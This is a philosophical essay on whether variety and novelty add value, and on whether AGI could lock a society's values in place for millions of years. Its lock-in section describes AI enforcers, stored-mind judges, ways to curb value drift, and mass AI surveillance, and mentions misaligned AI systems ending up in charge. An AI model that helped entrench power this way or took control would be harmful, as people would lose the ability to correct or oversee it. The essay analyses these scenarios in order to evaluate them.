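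Even a good protection has to be enforced, and the dispute with Hanson extends to enforcement. A ban on unlicensed copying would require inspectors wherever there are powerful computers. Someone who thinks any institution with that much power will eventually abuse it could agree with all of the ban's terms and still vote against it.

People also disagree about whether ongoing change is good in itself, and no choice of protections would settle that. Suppose a society makes only a few basic rights permanent, and its people are free to change everything else but never do. They keep listening to critics and still prefer things as they are. Those who want permanent protections have them, and those who fear moral error have little left to object to. Only someone who values ongoing change for its own sake would still say this society is missing something important.

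## Whether new kinds of life and experience are worth more than repetition

A free society that never changes its ways will repeat much the same kinds of lives for as long as it lasts. If those lives are good, each generation seems to add as much value as the one before. Someone who finds this society lacking could reply that repeated kinds of lives are worth less, so the thousandth generation to live a certain way adds less than the first.

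### Seeing the same painting twice

The philosopher Franz Brentano and his students suggested that variety can make a combination of goods better, an idea Roderick Chisholm (1986) developed in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value*. Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, retells Chisholm's example. Suppose that looking at a painting is slightly better than listening to a piece of music. If you are also going to see an exact copy of the painting, it may be better to choose the music, because hearing the music and seeing the painting once is worth more than seeing the same painting twice.

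G. E. Moore had stated the general principle in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Carlson thinks this formulation fails because, in Chisholm's example, there is no meaningful sum for the whole to differ from. We can add lengths because a longer plank stays longer when we attach the same piece of wood to both planks. Adding values would make sense only if they behaved the same way, but the painting is better than the music on its own and worse once we add the copy to both.

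We could try to save the sum by saying that the music gains value when we combine it with a painting, and so becomes the better of the two. Carlson finds this arbitrary, since we could equally say that one or both viewings lose value when we see the same picture twice. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, suggests another approach. He thinks "Smith is pleased" may have no value until we know what Smith is pleased about, which might be somebody else's pain. In the same way, seeing a painting might have no definite value until we know what else people have seen.

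People may also prefer the music simply because they tire of paintings. To exclude this explanation, we have to suppose that the second viewing is just as absorbing as the first. Some people will still choose the music, but the choice is then less obvious.

Brentano also believed in the goodness of progress, meaning that a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to one that goes from better to worse, even if both contain the same total good. But this principle favours improvement, and gives no reason to value a society's move from one good way of life to another that is equally good.

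### A civilisation without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a much more extreme kind of repetition, in which a mind with almost every human value except boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost nearly everything worthwhile. MacAskill quotes this passage in his replies to critics of his own theory.

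Any capable civilisation would need curiosity to do science and build things, but only as a means. Once it had found the best experience and learned how to produce it, it would have nothing left to explore.

Nobody in this future feels bored, so the objection to it can't be that its inhabitants are unhappy. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* discusses a similar case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which Peer alters his mind to make himself love carving table legs. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one table leg if there was something to learn from it, but he couldn't imagine carving 162,329 of them.

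The replayed moment lacks variety, but it also lacks friendship, growth and any effect on the world, and we might be reacting to those losses. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill wrote in the course of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, offers a cleaner comparison. In a world called Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two of them alike. In Homogeneity, the same number of people all lead exact copies of the best life in Variety. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but most theories of population ethics favour Homogeneity, for the following reason:

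1. Start with Variety and raise everyone's wellbeing to the level of the best life. Nobody loses and nearly everyone gains, so this is an improvement.
2. Replace all these lives with copies of the best one. There are still as many people at the same level of wellbeing, so the new world is equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

A defender of variety has to reject the second step and say that it matters what kinds of lives exist, as well as how good they are for the people living them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this but points out that the same objection would rule out any final value in art or the natural environment, a consequence Thornley may be willing to accept.

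A reader commenting on MacAskill's replies doubts that simple addition leads to identical people. If friendship is good for us and requires friends who differ from us, the best life can't be lived among clones. The sum would then be highest if we copied whole communities, perhaps an improved Earth many times over, which the reader finds much less disturbing. The fixed world resembles the copied Earths far more than it resembles Yudkowsky's replayed moment, so the horror of the replayed moment is weak evidence against the fixed world.

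### Whether a copied experience is another experience

Repeats would add no value if they weren't further experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two experiences or only one when two brains are in exactly the same state. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom accepts Duplication. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. And if our universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure.

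He also argues from measurement. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure it as 3.1 kelvin. We can trust our reading because accurate readings are far more common than misleading ones. But if Unification is true, each possible experience of reading an instrument occurs exactly once, however many brains have it, so accurate readings are no more common than misleading ones.

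Bruno (2008), writing on a mailing list, called the argument about pain in an infinite universe "wishful thinking", since a theory isn't false just because it would make ethics awkward. Bostrom could answer that part of what we mean by counting experiences is how the count bears on ethics and evidence. The measurement argument is also harder to dismiss, because without measurements we would have no reason to think the universe is infinite.

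Neither answer settles whether variety is valuable. If Duplication is true, the thousandth replay of a joyful moment is a real experience, but it could still be worth less than the first. If Unification is true, an exact replay is worth nothing, but changing the colour of a curtain in the background would restore its full value. MacAskill notes that the ideal future would then contain a huge number of almost identical lives, which is not what people who value variety want. Two people in the fixed world would also almost never have exactly the same experience, so Unification would barely reduce that world's value.

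### Two ways of adding up a hundred lives

Suppose there are 100 good lives, each with a wellbeing of 1. If we value them by adding up their wellbeing, they are worth 100, whether they are identical or all different.

Suppose that each further copy of a kind of life counts for less. If the lives of one kind have a total wellbeing of x, let their value be Kx/(K + x), where K is a limit that no number of copies can exceed. We then add the values of the different kinds. A simplified model in *The Saturation View* uses this curve with K equal to 1. The table assumes that the varied lives are too different to count as copies of one another.

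| Method | 100 identical lives | 100 varied lives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 100 | 100 |
| Discount with K = 1 | 0.99 | 50 |
| Discount with K = 100 | 50 | 99 |
| Discount with K = 1,000,000 | 99.99 | just under 100 |

When K is 1, the second copy adds only a third as much as the first life. When K is 100, copies lose value more slowly, and the hundredth adds about a quarter as much as the first. When K is a million, the discount makes almost no difference to such a small population.

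MacAskill prefers the mild version of the discount for repeated lives. He thinks that two people in bliss are much better than one, even if they are exact copies, and that the discount should matter only when there are enormous numbers of near-copies. Under his full theory, similar lives also count partly as copies of each other, so trivial differences between them add little variety.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter rejects even this, arguing that from the point of view of the universe, a new happy person is always a delight, however many similar people already exist. The discount may better describe how observers lose interest in copies than what the copies are worth.

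### What the discount costs

The discount means we can't ignore people whom our choice doesn't affect, as we could if we simply added up wellbeing. Suppose K is 100, and a society can create either a traditional life with a wellbeing of 1 or a new kind of life with a wellbeing of 0.5. If nobody has lived the traditional life before, it adds 0.99 and the new kind adds about 0.50, so the traditional life is better. But if archaeologists then discover that 100 ancient Egyptians lived in exactly that way, the traditional life adds only 0.25, and the society should create the new kind, even though it is half as good for the person who lives it.

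This seems strange, because the Egyptians are long dead and gain nothing either way. MacAskill replies that only very similar lives affect one another, and that a few thousand Egyptians would make no noticeable difference if the ceiling is high. If exact copies of Egyptian society had existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new.

The reader who raised the point about friendship also suggests that, in an infinite universe, every kind of life may already exist infinitely many times. Every kind would then have reached its ceiling, and nothing we do would add any value. Bostrom makes a very similar objection to Unification. MacAskill's preferred solution is to use a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life still counts as an improvement. Preventing a famine would then still be better than not preventing it, but only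 by an infinitely small amount.

The discount could also lead us to help people with unusual lives before ordinary people who are worse off. MacAskill therefore leans towards applying it to experiences instead of whole lives. That would weaken the discount as an argument against the fixed world. Love, grief and music could all continue there, so freezing its institutions might remove only a small part of the range of experience.

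Suffering is perhaps the most serious problem. If the thousandth joy counts for less than the first, the thousandth case of torture seems to count for less too, and hardly anyone believes that. We could discount only repeated joy, but we would need a reason to treat suffering differently. MacAskill considers very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. *The Reified Referent*, a critical essay by someone who gives priority to reducing suffering, adds that people who value variety may end up widening the range of both good and bad experiences at the expense of tranquillity.

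### Boredom and immortality

Philosophers have argued about repetition within a single life for much longer. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir that kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her anymore, and she lets herself die.

Bernard Williams thinks something like this would happen to any immortal whose character stayed the same. Only so many things can matter to a particular person, and eventually she will have done them all. If her character changed enough to keep her interested, she might have no reason now to look forward to the distant future, because the person enjoying it would have so little in common with her.

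John Martin Fischer replies that some pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain to prove you can may be worth it only once, but people go back to good food and music after a break with as much enjoyment as ever. According to notes for the podcast Mortality Matters, his discussion suggests that repetition can't exhaust whatever is valuable in itself. If this is right, Chisholm's second painting is worth as much as the first. August Gorman argues more cautiously that an endless life could go well for people with certain traits, but that nobody is in a good position to know whether they have them.

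Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, thinks the main threat to a meaningful endless life is change in what the world offers, rather than repetition. Someone who loves opera might have more to fear from the end of opera than from hearing too much of it. If so, an immortal's life would be more likely to stay meaningful in the fixed world than in ours.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) that 342 years is nothing compared with eternity. He generously supposes that a human brain could have 100 trillion cells, each with 100 trillion distinguishable states. The number of possible experiences would then be finite, though it would have more than a quadrillion digits. After having them all, an immortal must either repeat them endlessly, forgetting each time that she has had them before, or change beyond recognition and have experiences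 that no human could have.

Some readers objected that an immortal needn't pass through every possible state, just as the digits of an irrational number can go on forever without including a nine. Schwitzgebel answers that leaving states out only means the immortal faces the choice sooner. Perry (2004) describes a possible middle way, a life of endless growth in which the immortal can always recall her past. Memory would give her a real link to her earlier self, but she would need more and more of it, and eventually her human life would be a tiny part of what she remembered.

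### From one life to a civilisation

A civilisation doesn't get bored as Elina Makropulos does, because new people keep replacing the old ones. In a comment under his post, Schwitzgebel describes a woman with severe amnesia who kept begging her son to take her to Las Vegas, saying that she never got to go there any more. He took her, and the day they returned she began begging again. A second trip would presumably have been as good for her as the first. Each new generation in the fixed world is in a similar position, except that its members really are having their experiences for the first time.

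MacAskill thinks the argument carries over anyway. Most people who could choose a very long life would prefer many wonderful experiences to one perfect moment repeated, even if they knew they would never be bored. He adds the utilitarian idea that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. We could then judge a world by imagining we had to live every life in it, one after another, and we would want those lives to be varied.

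But imagining that we remember the earlier lives adds a boredom that the people themselves would never feel, and imagining that we forget them returns us to the Las Vegas example. A varied life may also be better partly because one person lives all of it and can compare its parts or learn from them. When the experiences belong to different people who never meet, nobody can do this. Someone who values variety across lives therefore has to say that it makes the world better without making it better for anyone. That view is coherent, but our preferences about our own lives give it little support.

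The worry about changing beyond recognition carries over even less well to a civilisation. An immortal has to ask whether she would still be the same person after so much change, but parents don't expect their children to be them. A civilisation could therefore keep producing new kinds of life without any individual having to survive the change, although people attached to present ways of life would have reason to regret it.

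Schwitzgebel has come to view repetition favorably, at least on the largest scale. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023), he asks whether a cosmos where everything happens twice is twice as good as one where it happens once, and he recommends celebrating the possibility that the cosmos repeats itself forever.

### Variety at one time and novelty over time

Suppose a civilisation lasts for 100 generations, with 100 people in each, and everyone has a wellbeing of 1. It can be diverse or uniform at any one time, and it can stay the same or keep changing. The table again uses the discount with K = 100.

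| History | Lives of each kind | Simple sum | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always lives in the same way | 10,000 of one kind | 10,000 | 99 |
| The same 100 ways of life exist side by side in every generation | 100 of each of 100 kinds | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone in a generation lives alike, but each generation lives in a new way | 100 of each of 100 kinds | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| No two people ever live in the same way | 1 of each of 10,000 kinds | 10,000 | 9,901 |

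The discount gives the diverse civilisation that never changes exactly the same value as the uniform one that always changes, because it depends only on how many lives of each kind there are, not on when they occur. Someone who thinks the changing civilisation is better therefore needs a reason to care about the order of events, since the value of variety alone doesn't support that view.

If we could otherwise expect the most varied history, a uniform fixed world loses 99% of the value, which meets every threshold for existential catastrophe used earlier. A fixed world with 100 ways of life loses just under half, which meets none of them. If K is a million, even the uniform fixed world loses only about 1%.

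The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* offers one possible reason to care about the order in which kinds of life appear. It criticises MacAskill for imagining all possible experiences laid out on a fixed map, and holds that people discover what is worth caring about only by living. A planner with the complete map could create every kind of life at once, which would produce plenty of variety but no discovery. Anyone who thinks that future is missing something values discovery itself, which is a different good from variety and needs its own defence.

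We can test the value of variety and novelty separately. For variety, we can imagine a thousand planets that never make contact, whose people are equally happy, and ask how much of that happiness, if any, would be worth giving up to make the planets differ. For novelty, we can compare the two middle histories in the table and suppose that nobody in either learns anything from the other ways of life. If people then no longer prefer the changing civilisation, they probably valued change for what people learn from it.

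Brentano thought that comparisons like these could give us knowledge. He held that we sometimes love a thing and experience this love as the only fitting response, much as we see that a judgement is evidently true (Dewalque 2019, *Brentano's Case for Optimism*). Chisholm similarly defined the better of two things as the one that anybody who considered just those two would be required to prefer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Roderick Chisholm*). But MacAskill reports that some of his readers feel sure that Homogeneity is best. A survey could show how many people agree with them, but not whether they are right.

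It may be more useful to ask which consequences people can accept. A world is varied only if its lives differ from one another, so anyone who values variety across lives for its own sake must accept that the value of one life depends on other lives, including, in principle, those of the ancient Egyptians. Valuing novelty has the same consequence, because something is new only in relation to what came before. Someone who cannot accept this can still object to the fixed world, but only on the grounds that its people would be worse off or that its values might be wrong.

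## Whether a society's values could be fixed for millions of years

We have stipulated that the fixed world never changes. But if every real society eventually changes, whatever its founders want, nobody needs to decide how bad a permanent end to change would be. No government has lasted even ten thousand years, which suggests that real societies do always change.

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that such lasting values are feasible, not that they are likely. They say that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that its own founders could never change.

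### How an institution could keep its values

If the government of a united world wanted its constitution to last, it would have to store the constitution without loss, find agents to enforce it, keep those agents from drifting away from it, and prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

A written constitution isn't enough to fix a society's values, because later generations will face questions it doesn't answer. We can't find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about new technologies, for example, because they recorded too little of their views. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds. The government could keep a digital copy of a founder's brain, if such copying becomes possible, or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. A court could later start up the stored mind and ask it what to do.

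Computers can correct damage to stored data by keeping several copies of each bit, comparing them regularly and going with the majority. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong when the computer checks. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in two billion with eleven. A meteor that hits a data centre damages all the copies there at once, so the government would also need to spread them around the world.

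Enforcement is harder because governments now depend on soldiers and officials who have their own desires and may join a coup. AI systems could replace them, but only if they were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued their intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but think that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of it. The systems don't need to be more capable than people. They can also be slow and expensive, because a government without rivals can spend years testing them. Their values need only be close to the founders' values, and may still be closer than those of the founders' great-grandchildren. If nobody ever solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than human politics to continue.

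Error correction keeps a program intact, but an intact program can still reach different conclusions after learning something new. The government could limit this kind of drift as follows:

1. When a difficult case comes up, it starts several fresh copies of the original judge, which have had no time to drift.
2. It tells each copy the relevant facts in a different order or with a different summary.
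3. The copies discuss the case and take a majority vote, which removes most random errors.
4. Systems that need long experience, such as those doing engineering research, work under supervisors that engage less deeply with the subject. The government resets them to a tested state as often as the work allows.

A vote doesn't correct an error that all the copies share. If a philosophical argument would persuade every fresh copy to abandon the constitution, they would all vote to abandon it. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such arguments by halting philosophy, and in the extreme case all technological and social change. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would examine them.

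This makes the fixed world more feasible but less attractive, because it would rule out the open criticism that could show whether that world's values were right. Finnveden and colleagues add that all societies that keep thinking about ethics might come to behave in much the same way, in which case only societies that refused to think about ethics could make very different values last.

The last requirement is to prevent disruption. They assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, so it can build far more loyal AI systems than there are people. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips that probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain, and they expected the price to fall. A rich world government could therefore afford to have an AI system watch every citizen, though this would probably be unnecessary. It might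 be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found rival civilisations in space. People could still be free to vote. They are most unsure about hacking, because one flaw might affect an entire centralised system.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord put the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run civilisation should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global harm mostly by filling the air with dust, which kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power instead.

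Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure of those about alignment and drift, because they can't show they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. They make exceptions for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than ours, and for the eventual end of usable resources.

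### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill accepts this argument in his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, but he doesn't think permanence requires a world government. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. He also lists other developments that could make values last:

- **Immortality:** if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, every member of the Politburo and the army could have been Stalin, and none of them would have had to die.
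- **Designed successors:** people may be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. Citizens designed to support a regime would need no surveillance.
- **Self-modification:** a community could put pressure on its members to alter their own minds so that they can never accept views it finds abhorrent.
- **Technological maturity:** no new invention could upset the balance of power.
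- **Concentrated power:** a dictator or a world government has no outside competitors to put pressure on it to change.
- **Defence-dominance:** if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology. He estimates that small probes could reach every star system in the Milky Way, and other galaxies too, using only minutes or hours of the sun's total output.

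Unlike the rest of the list, defence-dominance could preserve variety. A thousand star systems could each fix different values, but people born in a bad one might have no hope of rescue.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could gain permanent control even if they lacked the technology for it when they took power. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can secure their position for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If they can continue in this way, they have reached what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Society might therefore pass the point of no return well before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

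Because each period is twice as long as the last, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. If each period has a 10% chance of ending in failure, the chance of getting through all 17 is only about 17%. But if the leaders learn from experience, so that the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, their chance of never failing is about 81%. Escape velocity therefore requires the risk per period to keep falling even though the periods keep getting longer.

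According to *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a later post by MacAskill, a society's values can become fixed without a long-term plan, for instance if the world agrees on a few minimal norms and gradually adds to them. In a benign version the post describes, the leading country might pause advanced AI development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs another. A short pause that few people would oppose could then grow into a long reflection.

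MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how much possible futures differ in value, weighted by probability, and it falls when events settle which kind of future we will get. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his judgement, not the result of a model.

An expected fall of a third in the variance of the future's value by 2100 is compatible with very different forecasts. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The fall could mean that the odds will have moved from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other. It could also mean a one-in-three chance that the outcome will be completely settled by then, with the odds otherwise staying at 50:50. Only the second forecast includes anything like a world with fixed values.

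### Change that dries up

Values might also stop changing without anyone trying to fix them. A reader's comment under another of MacAskill's posts, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, gives a short argument for this:

1. Changes in technology, the economy and population are important causes of change in values and institutions.
2. After a burst of AI-driven growth and space settlement, those changes will become much slower.
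3. Values and institutions will therefore change much more slowly too.

Finnveden and colleagues describe similar conditions under which values might stabilise by default. People would have reached technological maturity and stopped dying of old age. They could easily give AI systems any goal, and no goal would make a system better at gaining power.

The argument supports a slowdown in how values change, but not a complete stop. Even if values changed a thousand times more slowly than they have over the past 300 years, a million years would still bring more than three times as much change as those 300 years did. Some large changes also had little to do with technology or growth, such as the Roman Empire's adoption of Christianity in the fourth century.

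If rulers fix a society's values deliberately, people who want something else will meet armed resistance. If values stop changing without anyone intending it, people may still be able to change their laws, and someone who notices the stagnation could start a new movement. But a society might drift into this state without ever debating it, because there would be no plan to oppose.

### Hanson's doubts

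Hanson thinks MacAskill overstates how much immortality would help fix a society's values. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he points out that cities, firms and clubs can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a single lifetime, and living longer would presumably give them more time to do so. Software doesn't age either, but programmers know that it "rots".

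Hanson's post *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays. Customers want new features and the hardware changes, so programmers keep adding patches. Once-separate parts of the program come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work. Programmers can reorganise the code, but eventually they almost always rewrite it from scratch. Legal systems also become more tangled with time, and older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson suspects that a world government might decay in the same way, though he poses this as a question.

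These examples mostly involve systems that have to adapt. An old program still does what it always did on the same kind of machine, but it becomes useless because the world around it changes. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a civilisation that tries to keep its values while growing and inventing, but much weaker against a government that has no rivals and can forbid change. Even that government would need enough technology to leave Earth within a billion years or so, before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

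In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik explains why self-improving AI systems could be especially unstable. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that if each change to an AI's own design carries an independent risk of failure, at least one of a billion changes is bound to go wrong. Even a one-in-a-million risk per change would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a million changes, and practically no chance of surviving a billion. An AI that could prove each change safe would avoid this problem, but Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for systems that learn. Fresh copies of an old judge would also avoid it, because they never change, but they may not understand the more advanced systems they are supposed to judge.

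Tomasik leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve. But he also suggests that they may eventually become stable, much as a ball that rolls around for long enough may fall into a golf hole and stay there. He expects a lot of drift before that happens, so the values that eventually last could be as alien to us as ours would be to a small mammal of 50 million years ago.

Hanson also objects that Earth's civilisation will meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in will last forever. Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away, but they add that contact might not end a lock-in, because territory that is easy to defend could stay unchanged.

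Still, how long a lock-in lasts matters. Suppose humanity stays on Earth for another billion years and every year counts equally. A comfortable fixed world that ended after a million years, with no lasting damage, would reduce the future's value by at most 0.1%, far too little for an existential catastrophe on Greaves's test. A fixed world that lasted until the aliens arrived would take up the whole billion years.

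Hanson has since become more worried. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world government that pursues a long-term goal using futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies through betting markets. Such a government might avoid collapse, and he admits he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values.

### What has lasted so far

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied methods for studying human mortality to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply during roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This partly supports Hanson's suspicion that governments decay. People's risk of death keeps doubling as they age, so hardly anyone lives past 100, but because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted for millennia.

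In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, Tim Lenton, one of the researchers, says that societies that pulled through crises "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If so, they survived by giving up some of what a lock-in is meant to preserve.

Religions have often outlived states, but they too have changed. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70, Jews kept their scriptures but stopped sacrificing animals, which had been central to their worship. Tomasik thinks the early Christians would regard many liberal churches today as heretical. Because a text can survive for thousands of years while readers' views of what it requires change, Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds rather than relying on texts alone.

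Rulers have also tried to fix religion by force. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, and gave one monument a name declaring that Aten's monuments were sturdy forever. After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of his buildings. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 they had disappeared from Europe. But less than two centuries later, the Reformation split the Catholic Church. Eliminating a competing set of values seems to have been easier than keeping one's own from changing.

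The longest case of cultural persistence is a ritual of the GunaiKurnai people of southeastern Australia, which lasted without writing or a state. *Archaeological evidence of an ethnographically documented Australian Aboriginal ritual* (David, Mullett and colleagues, 2024) describes the excavation of two miniature fireplaces, about 11,000 and 12,000 years old, in a cave in GunaiKurnai country. Each contained a single trimmed stick of *Casuarina* wood that had been burned only briefly and had traces of animal or human fat on it. In 1887, the ethnographer Alfred Howitt described GunaiKurnai medicine men and women fastening fat to a stick and placing it before a small fire to harm a victim. The specialists who identified the wood and fat had not read these accounts, so the accounts can't have influenced their results.

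David and colleagues conclude that some 500 generations passed on the practice almost unchanged. They note that archaeology can recover only material remains. The people of 12,000 years ago may have made the same objects for a different purpose, and we can infer little from the fireplaces about whether they had the same morals. Even so, the find shows that a particular custom can last about 12,000 years with no army or computer to protect it, though that is only about 1% of a million years.

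### Whether the causes of past change will end

MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably yet always comes to rest. This comparison proves little by itself, since not everything that moves slows down. His argument depends on whether the causes of change will end, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss four of these causes.

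| Cause of past change | Example | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | World government or very strong defences |
| Death and succession | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Immortal rulers or AI officials |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Technological maturity |
| Rebellion | Soldiers carry out a coup, or allow one | Loyal AI soldiers |

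Removing only one of these causes would make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if nobody aged. If each of the four causes had a 1% chance of bringing down a regime in any given year, the regime would last about 25 years on average. Removing one cause would raise this to about 33 years, and removing three to 100. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to reduce its total annual risk to one in a million, including the risk from causes that nobody has thought of.

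So MacAskill is right that the fall of past regimes is weak evidence about a regime that had removed all four causes. But judging by history, removing all of them would be very difficult, and only AI seems able to remove several at once. Whether lock-in is feasible therefore depends mainly on whether people can build AI systems whose values don't change. If they can, a lock-in lasting millions of years looks possible. Otherwise, the future might still be terrible, but human choice probably won't lock it in.

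Researchers could get some evidence by letting AI systems learn for long periods and then checking whether they still agree with fresh copies of themselves. They could also give copies the same facts in different orders and see whether the copies reach the same decisions. Steady agreement, even about situations unlike anything the systems met in training, would support Finnveden and colleagues' view. Hanson's view would gain support if organisations that relied on AI to enforce their rules kept having to rewrite either the rules or the AI. To learn whether change might gradually stop, we could look at whether values change more slowly in countries where the population and economy have stopped growing.

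No experiment can show directly that a system will last a million years. If researchers simulated 10,000 separate centuries of an institution's life and never saw its values drift, they could be 95% confident only that the risk of drift was below about 3 in 10,000 per century. At that level of risk, the institution would have about a 5% chance of keeping its values for a million years. Evidence against stability could come much faster. If fresh copies of a judge, informed in different ways, all abandoned the founders' values, that would reveal a flaw that a majority vote among the copies could not fix.

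## What physics and artificial-life experiments show about endless novelty

Someone who objects to the fixed world because nothing new will ever appear there is comparing it with a world where new things keep appearing forever, which is fair only if such a world is possible. Physics may limit how much novelty the universe can hold, and most of the computer systems that researchers have designed to produce endless novelty have stalled.

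### Why a closed system repeats itself

A row of seven light bulbs, each on or off, can show 2⁷ = 128 patterns. If a fixed rule turns each pattern into the next and nothing outside interferes, some pattern must recur within 128 steps. The same patterns then follow it as before, so the row repeats that cycle forever. Any finite, isolated, deterministic system eventually repeats in this way, and a row of w on-off cells must do so within 2^w steps.

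The limit rises very fast as a system grows. A row of 300 cells has more possible patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the argument doesn't imply that novelty will end soon. Fixed rules don't have to be dull either. The rules of chess have barely changed for centuries, and players still find new games. But a system can repeat long before it reaches the limit, and most small ones do.

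Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, looked for ways to postpone the repetition. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that acts on it. The organism's evolution is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Unbounded evolution:** its sequence of states, or of rules, goes on for more than 2^w steps without repeating, which no isolated row of the same width could do.
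- **Innovation:** its sequence of states is one that no isolated row of the same width could produce under any fixed rule.

For example, if the pattern 0110 leads to 1001 at one time and to 1111 at another, the row is innovative, because a fixed rule always gives the same pattern the same successor.

Adams and colleagues tested this on elementary cellular automata. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight triplets, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The organism's rule could change in one of three ways. In some runs, each output had a 50% chance of flipping at every step. In others, the organism took its rule directly from the pattern of an eight-cell environment. In the rest, the change depended partly on the organism's own state, because the program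 flipped the output for any triplet that was at least as common in the organism as in the environment.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions.

| Width of organism | Isolated, fixed rule | Random rule changes | Rule taken from environment | Rule depends on own state, environment equally wide | Rule depends on own state, environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
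| 3 | 0 | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.05 | 11.54 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00047 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Isolated automata have a success rate of zero by definition. With random changes, the success rate fell by a factor of nearly 16,000 between widths 3 and 7, and every run ended in a random flicker between all 0s and all 1s. Taking the rule from the environment worked best in tiny rows, but at width 8 neither this method nor random change produced any successes. The success rate fell less with width for organisms whose rules depended on their own state, especially in a large environment. When the environment was only half as wide as the organism, none of these organisms succeeded at any width.

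Adams and colleagues point out that living cells also work this way, since genes produce proteins that switch genes on and off. A society that amends its laws in response to their effects looks similar, unlike the fixed world. This is only an analogy, though, and a seven-cell automaton runs out of patterns far sooner than a society would.

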